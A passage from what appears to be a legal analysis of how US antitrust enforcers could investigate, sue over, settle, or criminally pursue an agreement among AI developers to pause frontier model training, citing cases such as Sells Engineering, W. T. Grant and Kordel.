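The Division could act faster by giving its views in *Buist*. Federal law lets the Justice Department file a statement of interest in a private case, as it did in the coal suit. If the judge had to decide whether an agreement to slow down is per se illegal, the Division could give its opinion without investigating anyone. That opinion might persuade the judge, and developers would learn something from it about their own risk.

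### A civil investigative demand

If the Division suspected an agreement but could not prove one, it could send civil investigative demands, which Congress authorized in 1962. Much like a subpoena, a demand can require a company or individual to produce documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. The Division does not need a judge's approval to issue one, though the recipient can ask a court to set it aside. The Division could also send one to an auditor, whose contracts might show whether one developer's failed test would make the others stop too.

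An official who did not yet know whether a pause was a crime would keep more options open by starting with a civil inquiry rather than a grand jury. Division lawyers can use what they collect in a civil inquiry to bring a civil case, and can also give it to a grand jury. Grand jury material is harder to use in a civil case. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that government lawyers handling a civil case need a court order to see such material, and must show a particular need for it. The Court later let lawyers who had run a grand jury investigation keep using its material themselves when the case became civil.

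A demand might also end the pause by itself. Developers that received one would have to spend months handing over messages, and their lawyers would probably advise them to suspend the agreement in the meantime.

The FTC ended a comparable inquiry this way in August 2025, when Ferguson was already chair. Four heavy-truck makers and their trade association had promised California to follow its emission rules even if the state turned out to lack the authority to enforce them. The FTC investigated whether this was an unlawful agreement among competitors, and closed the investigation after the companies promised in writing not to enforce the deal or enter another like it. This is probably the best recent indication of how the present officials might treat a public-spirited agreement to restrict products, although California's involvement may have annoyed them most.

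### A civil suit

If the developers refused to end the pause, the Division could file a civil suit asking a court to forbid it. A civil suit would avoid most of the problems with a prosecution, including the higher standard of proof and the bar on appealing an acquittal. The Division could argue that the pause was per se illegal and, as a fallback, that it failed the rule of reason. An appeals court might then decide how the Sherman Act applies to a pause.

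A civil suit might also be quicker. The Division could request a preliminary injunction when it sued, and a judge could rule on the request within weeks or months. The case would not automatically end if the developers resumed training before then. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), about a man who sat on the boards of competing companies and resigned after the government sued, the Supreme Court held that stopping the challenged conduct does not by itself make a suit moot.

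A judge deciding on an injunction must also consider the consequences, including whether cancelling the agreement might lead to the release of a dangerous model. To reduce that risk, the judge could leave the testing terms in place or give the developers time to find safeguards. Safety evidence would clearly be relevant to that decision, but a judge in a per se criminal trial would probably exclude much of it.

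The injunction might achieve little, since each developer could still decide separately to wait. It would help most if a developer wanted to resume and was waiting only because of the agreement.

### A consent decree

A civil suit would most likely end in a settlement, and the Division often files its complaint and a proposed consent decree on the same day. A decree would let both sides avoid litigating whether a pause is per se illegal. It would also be more precise than a criminal conviction. For example, it could allow the developers to share tests, report dangerous capabilities and hire a common auditor, but forbid any clause that makes one developer's training depend on another's. A monitor could check compliance, as in the RealPage settlement.

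The Tunney Act, a 1974 law, normally requires the government to publish a proposed decree at least sixty days before it takes effect and respond to public comments. A judge must then find that the decree is in the public interest. The companies must also disclose their contacts with government officials about the decree, except contacts with the Justice Department made only by their lawyers in the case. That disclosure could be valuable given what Semafor reported about Live Nation, and a decision not to indict doesn't require it.

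A decree's main drawback is that it can last for years. The carmakers' decree restricted the sharing of pollution research long after the original agreement. An AI decree written in 2027 would have to use terms such as "frontier model", which might mean something different by 2030. The parties can ask the judge to change a decree, but that could take too long if developers needed to cooperate in an emergency. A sensible decree would expire early and include a quick way to get permission to cooperate.

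### When a civil case could turn criminal

A civil inquiry gives the developers no immunity. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that the government can pursue civil and criminal cases over the same conduct, though it suggested that officials may not bring a civil action solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. A civil settlement doesn't prevent a later indictment either, unless the Division promises not to bring one.

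A side deal would most easily turn the inquiry criminal. If investigators found that four developers had announced a six-month pause and also privately agreed not to cut subscription prices until it ended, or had divided up their large business customers, the Division would have an ordinary price-fixing or market-allocation case. It could charge only the side deal and avoid nearly all the difficult questions the pause raises about output, research and fair warning.

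Secrecy would also raise the risk of prosecution, even without an agreement on prices. If the published document described a six-week hold but the executives' messages showed they had agreed to six months, prosecutors could argue that the developers knew the real agreement was illegal. Hiding the pause from their own auditor would look even worse. Secrecy would not make the agreement per se illegal if it wasn't already, but the developers would lose much of the sympathy that makes an open safety agreement hard to prosecute.

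Destroying evidence can be a crime even if the pause itself was legal. Anyone who wilfully conceals or destroys material to avoid complying with a civil investigative demand faces up to five years in prison. A broader law on destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to twenty years, twice the maximum for violating Section 1. Since 2024 the Division and the FTC have said explicitly in their standard letters that companies must preserve disappearing messages. An executive who discussed the pause on Signal and left automatic deletion on after receiving such a letter could therefore be at greater legal risk than one who signed the agreement.

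Neeraj Jindal's only conviction was for obstructing the FTC's civil investigation of an alleged agreement on therapists' pay. The FTC settled the matter in 2018 without a fine, more than two years before the Division obtained its indictment.

Developers could also face criminal charges for disobeying a court order in a civil case. If a court ordered them to end a pause and they secretly continued it, the Division could ask the court to hold them in criminal contempt. It would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and that the developers wilfully disobeyed it, but it would not have to prove that the original pause was a crime.
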